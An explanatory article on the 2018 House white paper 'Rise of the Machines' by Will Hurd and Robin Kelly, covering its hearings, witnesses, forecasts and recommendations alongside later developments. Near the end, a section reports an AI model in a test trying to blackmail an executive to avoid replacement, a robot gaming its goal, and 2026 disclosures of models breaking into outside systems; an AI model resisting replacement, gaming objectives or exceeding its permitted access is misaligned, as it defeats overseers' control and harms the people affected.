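# "Rise of the Machines": the 2018 Hurd–Kelly House report on artificial intelligence policy

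## The report, its authors and the hearings behind it

*Rise of the Machines* is a 15-page paper on artificial intelligence (AI) policy by US Representatives Will Hurd, a Republican from Texas, and Robin Kelly, a Democrat from Illinois. They released it on 25 September 2018, after holding three hearings on AI in the subcommittee they led, the Subcommittee on Information Technology of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Hurd and Kelly defined AI as computational technology that "works and reacts in humanlike ways" and judged it still immature. They wanted the federal government to spend more on research and to check whether existing law covered the risks of AI before writing new rules. They also wanted algorithms to be "accountable and inspectable" when public agencies use them to make consequential decisions about people.

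In the 115th Congress (2017–2018), the Subcommittee usually worked on the government's own computing, including how agencies buy and secure technology and whether voting machines are safe. That helps explain why so much of its AI hearings dealt with the government as a user and funder of the technology.

### What kind of document it is

On the day the document came out, the House Oversight Committee called it a "report" in the headline of its press release, *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and a "white paper" in the text. "White paper" is the more exact term. In a white paper of this sort, a subcommittee's two leaders issue findings and recommendations in their own names, without legal force. Hurd was the subcommittee's chairman, from the majority party, and Kelly was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

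A committee report is more formal than a white paper. The committee submits it to the House, and it carries a number. *Activities of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2019), the committee's summary of its own work, is report number 115-1114. It credits the white paper to Hurd and Kelly and mentions no vote on it, either in the list of full-committee business meetings or in the account of the Subcommittee's work. By contrast, two days after the white paper's release, the full committee approved by unanimous consent a bill of Hurd's on the federal chief information officer. Unlike a white paper, a bill can become law if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

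Hurd and Kelly nonetheless wrote in the Subcommittee's name, with phrases such as "the Subcommittee recommends". A library catalogue lists them as the paper's authors and the Subcommittee as its publisher, which seems the fairest description. The recommendations are best read as a position that one senior Republican and one senior Democrat agreed on.

### The two authors

Hurd had a computer science degree, and one witness remarked on how rare that was in Congress. At the first hearing he said he would start asking agencies' chief information officers what they were doing to introduce AI, as part of the scorecard the committee used to grade agencies' management of technology. He said he wanted the series of hearings to produce a clear idea of what the United States needed to do to remain the world leader in AI.

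Kelly put more weight on harms to individuals. In her opening statements, she cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, two widely quoted studies of jobs at risk from automation, and the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax. All of these reappear in the white paper.

### The three hearings

Hurd and Kelly called the series "Game Changers". The first hearing, on 14 February 2018, was an introduction to the subject. Hurd wanted Congress to understand how AI was developing, what people used it for, and what the government might gain or risk by adopting it, as he explained in the transcript of *Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence Part I* (2018). The witnesses were:

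- Amir Khosrowshahi, chief technology officer of Intel's AI products group
- Charles Isbell, executive associate dean of computing at Georgia Tech
- Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute
- Ian Buck, head of accelerated computing at the chipmaker NVIDIA

Research funding was one of the two main points from this session that reached the white paper. Buck testified that US government research funding had stayed relatively flat while other governments raised theirs, and Khosrowshahi said it was not keeping pace with the rest of the industrialised world. Hurd and Kelly quoted both men but called them "one witness" and "another witness" in the body of the paper, so only the footnotes show that both worked for companies selling the chips on which AI runs. That interest was a reason to look for harder numbers, though it does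 not make their claim wrong. Kelly sought them when she asked how much the government should spend, but Etzioni suggested "much more than China" and admitted that he did not know China's exact figure.

Isbell made the other main contribution, arguing that an AI algorithm should be inspectable: people should be able to find out what kind of data it learned from, and it should be able to produce explanations of its decisions. Hurd and Kelly used his word "inspectable" in their recommendation on public agencies, although Etzioni had warned at the same hearing against legislating transparency. Khosrowshahi and Buck also asked the government to open its data to researchers, and Khosrowshahi endorsed the OPEN Government Data Act, a bill to make non-sensitive federal data publicly available.

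On 7 March the Subcommittee turned to the government itself. The question for this hearing was how federal agencies were using AI and how they could adopt it to serve citizens better. Hurd's own test was that dealing with the government should take less time, cost less money and be more secure, he told the witnesses in *Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence Part II* (2018). Four officials testified:

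- John Everett of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research
- Keith Nakasone of the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing
- James Kurose of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research
- Douglas Maughan of the Department of Homeland Security

Everett described DARPA's prize competitions for self-driving cars, and Hurd and Kelly later proposed a similar contest for AI. They also included Nakasone's account of a pilot project to automate routine paperwork in federal purchasing. Nakasone was careful to call this kind of automation a foundation for AI, but "Rise of the Machines" presents it as an example of AI in use.

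Kurose gave the most concrete evidence on funding in the series. He said NSF was spending about $122 million on core AI research and had left unfunded another $174 million in proposals rated competitive or highly competitive. Hurd responded "Wow", but the white paper omits the figure. He and Kelly wrote instead that the witnesses "universally supported" more money for research, which is too strong. When Stephen Lynch, a Democratic member, pressed Everett twice on whether more funding would help, Everett answered only that DARPA supported the president's budget request and that he spoke for DARPA.

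That budget request had been Kelly's main target at the March hearing. She said it would cut research and development outside the Defense Department by 21.2 percent. She put the cut to NSF at almost 29 percent, though Kurose replied that an addendum to the request had restored the agency's funding to its 2017 level. She also criticised the administration's hostility to immigrants, and in February she had spoken at length about the lack of women and minorities in the AI workforce. The white paper includes none of these complaints and cites the budget request as a sign that the Trump administration recognised the importance of AI. It was probably written this way so that both parties' leaders could sign it.

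The last hearing, on 18 April, was about policy. On its page for the hearing](#) the committee reduced the whole series to "one central question", the appropriate role of government. The transcript, *Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence Part III* (2018), has testimony from:

- Gary Shapiro, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body for 2,200 companies
- Jack Clark, strategy and communications director of OpenAI, which Hurd and Kelly described as a non-profit AI research company
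- Terah Lyons, executive director of the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded together with civil society groups and academics to work out good practice
- Ben Buchanan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard who studied cybersecurity

Buchanan shaped the paper's treatment of privacy. He warned that hackers may steal personal data collected for AI, that the people who hold it may misuse it, and that data gathered for one purpose may later serve another. Clark's influence is harder to trace, because Hurd and Kelly never cited his testimony. They did rely on a report he had co-written about malicious uses of AI. They also recommended the AI Index, a Stanford-linked project he helped run to measure progress in the field. This matched his call for the government to measure AI better. Clark had testified that existing regulatory tools "are and will be insufficient", but the white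 paper's approach to regulation starts from existing law.

Hurd promised that day to publish a summary "in the coming weeks". It took five months.

### Who was heard and who was not

Twelve people testified, and Hurd and Kelly cited seven of them in their footnotes: all four February witnesses, Nakasone from March, and Shapiro and Buchanan from April. The paper therefore relies more heavily on industry and academic researchers than you would expect from the witness list alone.

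The witnesses included nobody who had lost a job to automation or been sentenced to prison with the help of an algorithm. No trade union testified either, although Hurd and Kelly later advised agencies to consult unions about retraining. Lyons did tell the Subcommittee that any discussion of AI in criminal justice had to consider the communities it affects. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, was the closest to an outside advocate. It sent a written statement, which Hurd and Kelly quoted on due process and fairness. Staff from both parties also met privately with experts from academia, industry and government. Hurd and Kelly therefore relied on published studies and journalism for the effects of AI on workers and defendants.

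The absence of regulators is at least as awkward, because the report's central advice on regulation was to find out whether existing rules already cover AI well enough. The officials best placed to answer that question work at agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer privacy law, and the Food and Drug Administration, which had approved an AI tool for detecting wrist fractures that May. Neither agency sent a witness, and neither did the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Hurd and Kelly wanted to help set standards for AI safety and security.

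### The policy background, 2016–2018

The federal government had been studying AI for about two years by then. On 12 October 2016, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which made 23 policy recommendations, and a companion plan for federally funded research, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). A third report, on automation and the economy, followed in December. Hurd and Kelly drew on the first report to define narrow AI as systems that solve specific tasks, and they urged the Trump administration to build on all three.

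China issued a national plan for AI in 2017. Shapiro told the Subcommittee that the plan aimed to build a world-leading industry worth $150 billion by 2030, and that China had since announced a $2 billion AI research park in Beijing. Hurd and Kelly did not name the plan in the white paper, but they cited Chinese competition throughout their case for research money. The day after the paper's release, the Subcommittee held a further hearing, "Countering China", on Chinese efforts to acquire advanced technologies. The committee later listed this hearing with the three AI hearings, but it came too late to inform the paper.

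The Trump administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy also held a summit on AI in May 2018 and established a Select Committee on AI to bring agencies together. Hurd and Kelly called such actions "steps in the right direction" and asked for more. When their paper came out, the executive branch had already produced studies and a coordinating body, but Congress had produced little.

"Rise of the Machines" lists only six congressional hearings on AI to that date, three of them held by Hurd and Kelly. The Senate Commerce Committee had held one in 2016 and another in 2017, and the House science committee held one in June 2018. In a floor statement of 8 December 2020, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Kelly said that she and Hurd had "held the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence" in early 2018. But two of the six hearings listed in the white paper she co-wrote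 came earlier. The first was "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", which Senator Ted Cruz chaired on 30 November 2016 and which his office described as the first in Congress devoted solely to AI. Kelly may have meant the first in the House, which would be true according to the paper's list.

### How the paper is laid out

After an executive summary, Hurd and Kelly define AI, sketch its history from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines, and list current uses, from phone maps to tax preparation. They then argue that American leadership in AI matters for the economy and security but is no longer guaranteed. The longest section covers four challenges: workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use. They end the first three discussions with specific recommendations and the fourth with general advice to prepare. The next section, on the government's response, covers regulation, technical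 standards, open data, prize competitions and research funding. In a one-page conclusion, Hurd and Kelly ask every congressional committee to examine AI within its own jurisdiction.

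## What the report expected of AI

### Narrow and general AI

Hurd and Kelly expected AI to disrupt every sector of society through a collection of separate tools. They distinguished narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI solves a specific task, such as playing a strategy game, translating a text, driving a car or recognising an image. General AI can do more than one task and move between them "based on reasoning". They wrote that narrow AI was already in common use, that more general systems were underdeveloped, and that all the examples in their paper were of narrow AI.

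Hurd and Kelly cited two sources for both definitions: a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the Obama White House's National Science and Technology Council. The council's definition of general AI was much more demanding. It described a hypothetical future system that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". Hurd and Kelly's definition only requires a system to do several tasks and reason its way between them.

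These definitions can classify the large language models of 2026 differently. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and answer questions about tax law, depending on what the user types. Hurd and Kelly gave translation as an example of narrow AI, but a model that does many tasks looks like general AI by their definition, unless you deny that it moves between tasks by reasoning (a word they did not explain). By the council's definition, it is not general AI as long as people remain better at some kinds of thinking. Hurd and Kelly's distinction worked well enough for the systems of 2018, but it has no obvious place for a system that does many tasks with uneven skill.

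Because "Rise of the Machines" covered only narrow AI, it tied almost every danger it discussed to a particular use, such as a sentencing tool, a smart speaker or a self-driving car. This suited Hurd and Kelly's view that government should start from existing law, since an agency already oversees many of these uses. It also meant that they never had to ask who should be responsible for a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

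The report's other main judgement was that AI was "an immature technology", meaning that its abilities in many areas were still relatively new. Readers can infer little from this about how fast AI would mature. Neither the definitions nor the executive summary includes a milestone at which Congress should reconsider this judgement.

The council thought that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not fears of superintelligent machines were justified, so those fears should have "little impact on current policy". It also wanted the government to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and to monitor the field worldwide for early warning of important changes. Hurd and Kelly borrowed from the council's definitions but did not repeat its argument for setting general AI aside.

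### What the witnesses forecast

The most direct question about general AI came from Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had worked at MIT's AI lab in the 1990s and joined the February hearing as a guest. He asked how many years away AI was from passing the Turing test. In this test, a person exchanges text messages with a machine and with another human, and the machine passes if the person cannot reliably tell which is which. The House Subcommittee on Information Technology heard four answers:

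- Khosrowshahi said "Twenty-plus."
- Isbell said "the day after I die, because that's how these things usually work".
- Etzioni called it a test of human gullibility and feared that a machine would pass much sooner than people said. He put true human-level intelligence 20 to 25 years away "and beyond".
- Buck compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When Massie pressed him, he said "decades".

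Massie had also asked what breakthrough would deserve a prize. Etzioni named a system that could work across many tasks without people retraining it by hand each time, and said researchers were "very far from being able to do" this. Hurd and Kelly quoted his description in the white paper but replaced his remark about how far away it was with an ellipsis.

The subject came up again in April, when Hurd asked Lyons about the next technical milestone. She named systems that could handle more general tasks. Hurd asked whether that would take nine months, a decade or 20 years. She told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that it was probably decades away, but warned that the organisations in her partnership disagreed. She had been an officer of the White House subcommittee that developed the 2016 report, so her answer was not quite independent of it. Hurd then moved on to bias without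 putting the question to Clark, who was on the same panel and worked for an organisation that intended to build general AI itself.

Clark had already given a different picture in the *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018). He pointed out that image-recognition accuracy had risen from about 85 percent in 2012 to about 98 percent five years later, and that computers had become much better at producing fake images, audio and video. These advances relied on the same basic methods, many of them public, and ran on widely available hardware. He concluded that progress, "if anything", was set to accelerate.

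Clark gave no date for general AI, but he attached OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that treats it as something to plan for. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that developers might race one another without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing and start helping if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be that project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

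Clark mainly asked for better measurement. He complained that companies kept the performance of self-driving cars secret, that robotics lacked standard tests, and that there was little information about where governments and businesses were using AI.

The 2016 White House report was closer to the February witnesses' views. The council thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed the full range of human intelligence within 20 years (before late 2036). It also noted that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

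Hurd and Kelly kept very little of this beyond the idea of measuring progress. They left out all the timelines, Clark's warning about acceleration and the Charter. The white paper says that general AI was underdeveloped, but not that one of the organisations that testified was trying to build it.

### How those forecasts have fared

The method behind today's language models appeared while Hurd and Kelly were preparing their paper. In June 2018 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the first GPT paper. They trained a neural network to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then trained it a little further for each of 12 tasks, such as answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. It beat the best earlier results on nine of them.

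This model did not meet Etzioni's standard because it still needed separate training for each task. But most of the learning now happened once, before anyone had chosen a task. Hurd and Kelly could hardly have been expected to foresee how important this would become.

Machines passed the Turing test about seven years after Massie's question. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers for 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

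Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With only minimal instructions, they scored 36 and 38 percent. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation. ELIZA scored 23 percent, so the interrogators usually could and were not just guessing, although Etzioni's point about gullibility is still partly right. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games, while the most accurate ones said something strange or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

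Etzioni was right on Massie's actual question, and the estimates of 20 years or more were much too long. He was less accurate about who would make the progress. He had told Hurd that there was a great deal of basic research that Google, Intel and Facebook would not do, including work on common sense and natural language, but Facebook's parent company, Meta, built one of the two models that passed.

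Human-level intelligence is harder to check. The evaluation group METR tracks AI models' "time horizons", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

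The same models did less well on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Current models therefore do not yet meet the council's definition of general AI, though they do far more than the narrow systems Hurd and Kelly had in mind.

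Some forecasters expect the rest of the gap to close soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecast covers only one kind of work and may be wrong. But Etzioni's estimate of 2038 at the earliest now looks too cautious, as does the council's "very unlikely", which still has almost ten years to run.

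### Jobs

Hurd and Kelly wrote that AI's effect on the workforce might be positive, negative or neutral. They cited four studies that measure different things, and made no employment forecast of their own.

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, gave the highest figure, estimating that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk. Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of about 700 occupations, then added up the jobs in the occupations with the highest probabilities. The 47 percent is the share of jobs that machines might become able to do over a decade or two, not a prediction of how many workers will lose their jobs.

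The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, reported in *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) that up to a third of workers in the United States and Germany might need to find work in new occupations by 2030 if companies adopt automation quickly. That figure includes people who change occupations as well as any who end up without work.

Hurd and Kelly presented these two figures as evidence of harm, then cited studies that they said showed AI could "improve and increase jobs". One was a 2018 brief by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It found that about 14 percent of jobs in member countries had a high risk of automation. This does not support their point, because it is a lower estimate of the same kind of risk that Frey and Osborne studied and does not measure new or better jobs. The OECD's figure is lower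 largely because its researchers looked at the tasks people do in individual jobs, which vary a good deal within an occupation.

Only the fourth study fits the description. In it, the accounting firm Deloitte examined 140 years of British census data and found that new technologies had created more jobs than they eliminated. Because the study covers the past, it is reassuring only to the extent that AI resembles earlier machines. But in April, Buchanan had told the Subcommittee about two studies, which he believed were by MIT economists, and said that new jobs had not quickly replaced the lost ones in the case they examined. Hurd and Kelly cited him on the danger of job losses but left those studies out.

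Clark handled the disagreement between studies better. He listed estimates that automation would destroy 400 to 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and create 555 to 890 million, and he took the wide ranges as a reason to collect better data. At the hearing he admitted he had no good economic model to predict how many jobs a new industrial robot would eliminate in a manufacturing region.

It is too early to judge most of these numbers, since McKinsey's forecast runs to 2030 and Frey and Osborne's could run to 2033. The witnesses' predictions about which work AI would be able to do first are easier to check. Buchanan expected repetitive jobs to be most at risk in the near term and driving jobs to be threatened later. Isbell thought machines would replace many of the country's truck drivers, taxi drivers and cashiers, but would only change the work of intelligence analysts. In METR's tests,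 the clearest gains are in software, which is skilled and usually well-paid work. Like Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, these results are evidence of what machines can do. They don't show how many programmers have lost their jobs, and employers may be slow to act on them.

### Malicious use

Hurd and Kelly's discussion of misuse relied mainly on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, including Clark. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make cyberattacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace unless defences improved. Like them, Hurd and Kelly divided the danger into threats to digital, physical and political security.

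On digital security, the report also cited a survey by the security company Cylance, in which 62 percent of experts expected attackers to use AI within a year. The respondents were visitors to a hacking conference, so the survey shows little beyond what people in the industry feared in 2017. On physical security, the report cited an experiment in which university researchers used a few stickers to make a self-driving car's software misread a stop sign. The experiment was good evidence of a weakness, but not that criminals would try to exploit it.

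Hurd and Kelly's most specific forecast was about politics. They expected AI to make disinformation "exponentially more convincing", with fake videos of people saying things they never said, and to identify "with little human effort" the people most likely to believe it. The general direction of this forecast has proved correct. OpenAI reported in *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) that it had disrupted several covert campaigns that used its models, including one Russian operation that generated short political comments to post on the messaging app Telegram and an Iranian one that generated and translated long articles for a website.

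But these campaigns still depended on people, who mixed the AI-generated text with material they had written themselves or copied from the internet. OpenAI, which was judging the misuse of its own products, said the campaigns had not meaningfully increased their reach by using its services. In these cases AI helped with an old kind of operation, a smaller role than Hurd and Kelly predicted.

### Harm that nobody intends

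Apart from job losses, the harms in the white paper come from people who misuse AI or data, or from bad data. It describes hackers stealing personal information, hostile states spreading lies, and biased arrest records leading to biased predictions. Hurd and Kelly had no category for a system that acts against its operators' intentions. They did call for a standard to measure the "safety and security" of AI products, but did not say what kinds of unsafe behaviour it should cover.

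Hurd and Kelly left out the problem of unintended behaviour, although they had heard about it. In April Clark described a robot that OpenAI had trained to reach for a water bottle. It learned to pull the whole table towards itself, which met the goal it had been given but not in the way anyone wanted. Buchanan told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that research on AI safety had "barely scratched the surface" and that the risk was severe, though subtler than in the *Terminator* films. The National Science and Technology Council had also discussed unintended behaviour in 2016, especially when a system leaves the laboratory and meets situations its designers did not foresee. Whether Hurd and Kelly left the problem out by choice or oversight, they could have included it without assuming anything about general AI, because Clark's robot was a narrow system.

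Seven years later the subject had become much more prominent in Congress. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat who had sat on the 2018 Subcommittee, was now the ranking member of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. At its hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* on 25 June 2025, he began with medical uses of AI, a dangerous therapy chatbot and Chinese surveillance. He then played a clip from *The Matrix*, whereas Hurd had opened the 2018 hearings by saying that Hollywood's picture of AI was not accurate. Krishnamoorthi warned about AGI that escapes human control, and he was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act, to require such systems to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

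Clark testified again, as a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He said that someone could build "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and compared it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. His company was trying to build it, so he had an interest in Congress believing him. He said the two main risks were people misusing AI systems and systems taking actions "not intended by their creators". As an example of the second, he described a test in which Anthropic's model Claude learned that a fictional company was about to replace it and, in some runs, tried to blackmail the executive responsible.

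Clark told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that this was an extreme experiment and that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems that their operators had not meant them to enter.

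## What the report recommended, and the arguments for it

Hurd and Kelly spread their recommendations across the whole white paper. The table below collects them, with the bodies they expected to act.

| Subject | Recommendation | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Steadily increase federal research and development (R&D) spending | Federal government |
| Worker training | Plan retraining with educators, employers, workers and unions; teach federal staff AI skills | Federal, state and local agencies |
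| Privacy | Review how existing privacy law applies to AI and update regulations where necessary | Federal agencies |
| Bias | Make algorithms behind consequential decisions about people accountable and inspectable | Federal, state and local agencies |
| Malicious use | Consider how people could use AI to do harm, and prepare | Government in general |
| Regulation | Check whether existing law covers a risk before changing or adding rules | Federal government |
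| Safety standards | Support common ways to measure the safety and security of AI products | Federal government, with NIST in a key role |
| Open data | Pass, sign and carry out the OPEN Government Data Act | Senate, president and agencies |
| Grand Challenge | Hold a national competition to solve a problem using data | No body named |
| Oversight | Examine AI within each committee's jurisdiction | Congress |
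| Executive leadership | Build on the three Obama-era reports | Trump administration |

The recommendation on open data is the only one that names a bill to pass. None of the recommendations has a deadline, and the one on research funding has no dollar figure.

### More research money to keep the lead

Hurd and Kelly called an increase in federal research spending their chief recommendation. They argued that the United States led in AI partly because its government had invested heavily in research, but that this funding was now flat while China's was growing. They said that losing the lead to an authoritarian country would harm American security, the economy and the lawful use of weapons.

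Hurd and Kelly cited the $497 billion that the United States spent on R&D in 2015, the most of any country, as evidence of the government's past commitment. But that is the national total from all sources, and businesses provided most of it. In 2024 the federal government funded 19 percent of US R&D, or $194 billion, according to the Association of American Universities, a group of research universities.

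The hearings provided better evidence. Buck told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that the government had funded research on the first neural network in 1950, and that the United States led in self-driving vehicles because of DARPA's competitions. Hurd and Kelly described one in which no vehicle got further than 7.5 miles along a desert course in the first year, but 18 months later five of the 195 competing teams finished a 132-mile course. The original prize was only $1 million. This is a good argument for public money at an early stage, when companies cannot yet see a product, but it doesn't establish how much Congress should add to research budgets.

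Private money has since become much more important. Stanford's AI Index put US private investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Those figures make it hard to argue that the American lead still depends mainly on federal budgets. But federal money pays for things investors tend to neglect, such as basic research and training graduate students. AAU's *Federal Investment in Science* (2026) credits federally funded research with a quarter of business productivity growth since the Second World War, an estimate that calls for some caution because AAU's members receive much of that funding.

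### Did China overtake the United States?

Hurd and Kelly wrote that China's R&D funding grew 200 percent from 2000 to 2015. They also cited a National Science Board forecast that China would pass the United States by the end of 2018. Both claims cover all R&D, but they described the accompanying chart as showing China's "rapidly growing investment in AI".

The 200 percent figure also looks too low. At market exchange rates, China's R&D spending rose from 8 percent of the US total in 2004 to 44 percent in 2014, according to OECD (2026). Even if US spending had not grown, China's would have had to grow more than fivefold.

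The forecast was about six years early. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics found that the United States still spent the most on R&D in 2022. According to OECD (2025), China narrowed the gap in 2023, when its R&D spending grew by 8.7 percent and U.S. spending grew by 1.7 percent. Hourihan reported in *It's Official* that China moved ahead in 2024, spending $1.03 trillion compared with $1.01 trillion in the United States.

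Those totals adjust for purchasing power, because a dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar does in the United States. The result depends heavily on the adjustment. The OECD calculated that China's R&D spending in 2024 was 90 to 95 percent of America's using the price estimates for 2020, and about half at market exchange rates. In October 2026, a Chinese government statistician still described the country as the second-largest investor in R&D, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026).

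The purchasing-power figure is probably the better guide to how many researchers each country can employ. It is less useful for AI, which also needs advanced chips that companies buy at world prices. Neither total measures how much a country spends on AI.

Hurd and Kelly were still right about the direction of the trend. The American share of world R&D fell from 69 percent in 1960 to below 30 percent in 2023, according to *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026) by ITIF, a think tank that favours more public research. Some decline was inevitable as other countries grew richer, but China's growth was real and fast.

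### What losing the lead would cost

Hurd and Kelly cited Buchanan to support their claim that the United States must stay competitive in AI to avoid losing a decisive advantage in cybersecurity. Buchanan had been more cautious at the hearing, where he told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that it was uncertain whether automation would favour hackers or defenders in the long run.

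In their economic case, Hurd and Kelly mix up inventing AI with using it. Their main example was the General Services Administration's pilot project to automate purchasing paperwork. An agency can save time on paperwork whether the software comes from the United States or abroad. Leadership in AI matters more for the profits and jobs of the companies that sell it, and for access to the technology if another country restricts it.

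Hurd and Kelly argued that authoritarian states such as Russia and China would probably not adopt guidelines against aggressive uses of AI, so American leadership would help keep the use of AI in war lawful. At UN arms talks in Geneva in November 2026, the United States proposed a five-year path to an agreement that would not be legally binding. Russia, one of the countries Hurd and Kelly had warned about, also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

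The two countries are still not equivalent. American forces must follow humanitarian law with or without a new treaty, and the Pentagon has had its own policy on human judgement in autonomous weapons since 2012. But being a leader in AI has not made the United States support binding international limits.

The race argument doesn't require believing that America always behaves well. Etzioni (2018), in *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni*, said he feared powerful AI weapons more in the hands of terrorists or rogue nations than in those of the US military. He thought slowing American progress would be dangerous while China was trying to take the lead. This worry is reasonable, because if a rival gained a large military advantage, it might be too late to catch up.

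Hurd and Kelly used the AI race with China mainly to argue for research money, but others use it to argue against regulation. *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (Foxhall and Dey, 2026) describes a debate between Jodey Arrington, a Texas Republican who put winning the race first, and Chris Hyams, the former head of the jobs website Indeed. Hyams replied that China already regulates AI tightly and builds much of its work on American models. If America slowed down, he said, China would slow too, like a water skier behind a motorboat.

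Hyams's comparison holds only while China needs the boat, and China's research spending suggests it may not always need it. Still, he was right that a country can both compete and regulate. Hurd and Kelly make a sound case for funding basic research, though their spending figures are poor evidence for it. That case gives much less support to a general rule against regulating AI.

### Existing law first

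The February witnesses' advice fits the headline of Nextgov's *More Money, Fewer Rules Could Help AI Grow, Experts Say* (2018). Hurd and Kelly accepted the first half and turned the second into a procedure:

1. Does an existing set of rules already cover the risk to public safety or consumers?
2. If so, can those rules deal with it adequately?
3. If there is a gap, what needs changing or adding because of AI?

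"Rise of the Machines" also recommended that a "widely agreed upon standard" for measuring the safety and security of AI products be in place before any new regulation.

Hurd and Kelly's precedent was the internet in the 1990s. Congress passed some laws, including the Telecommunications Act of 1996, but they praised Congress for not "micromanaging" the web's development. *Testimony of Gary Shapiro* likewise credited American success to private leadership, government research and light regulation.

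The internet is an awkward example of light regulation for a paper so concerned about privacy. At the April hearing, Kelly cited the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data from up to 87 million Facebook users. Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that about nine years earlier, Facebook staff had told him Americans needed to get used to less privacy. Light regulation may have helped American companies grow, but Hurd and Kelly did not consider the harm to those companies' users.

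Hurd and Kelly had a stronger argument for regulating particular applications. Etzioni told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology that AI as a field was "amorphous" and hard to separate from other software. A law about AI in general might therefore cover too much or miss its target. It is easier to write rules for a self-driving car, or for a talking doll that records children. In his written testimony, Etzioni added that the laws governing a person or manufacturer should also govern their AI, so nobody could escape blame by saying the AI did it.

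Hurd and Kelly cited Shapiro for the same approach to privacy. He told the Subcommittee that the rules should depend on what information a situation warrants, but in writing he asked only that Congress not single AI out for "unnecessary over-regulation". He represented companies that would have to follow the rules.

The wrist-fracture software that Hurd and Kelly mentioned is an easy case for their procedure. It marks possible fractures on X-rays for a clinician to check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulated medical devices, so existing law covered the risk. The FDA could examine evidence of the software's accuracy before allowing its sale, so the law was also adequate and Congress did not need to pass an AI law. The agency then created a new category for this type of device, which gave later products a simpler route to market.

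Privacy is a harder problem because a company may profit from the practice that creates the risk. Buchanan told the House Subcommittee on Information Technology about a safeguard called differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that no one can be sure what any individual said. For example, in a survey that asks people whether they have committed a crime, each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" based on the second flip. When a share *p* of people have committed a crime, the expected share of "yes" answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. If 30 percent say yes, you can estimate that 10 percent have committed a crime without knowing which ones.

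Buchanan said some companies avoid such methods because seeing and combining people's data is part of their business model. Hurd and Kelly quoted his warnings but left out this explanation and the technique. A review of existing privacy law is a sensible start, but it will not change that incentive unless someone acts on the results.

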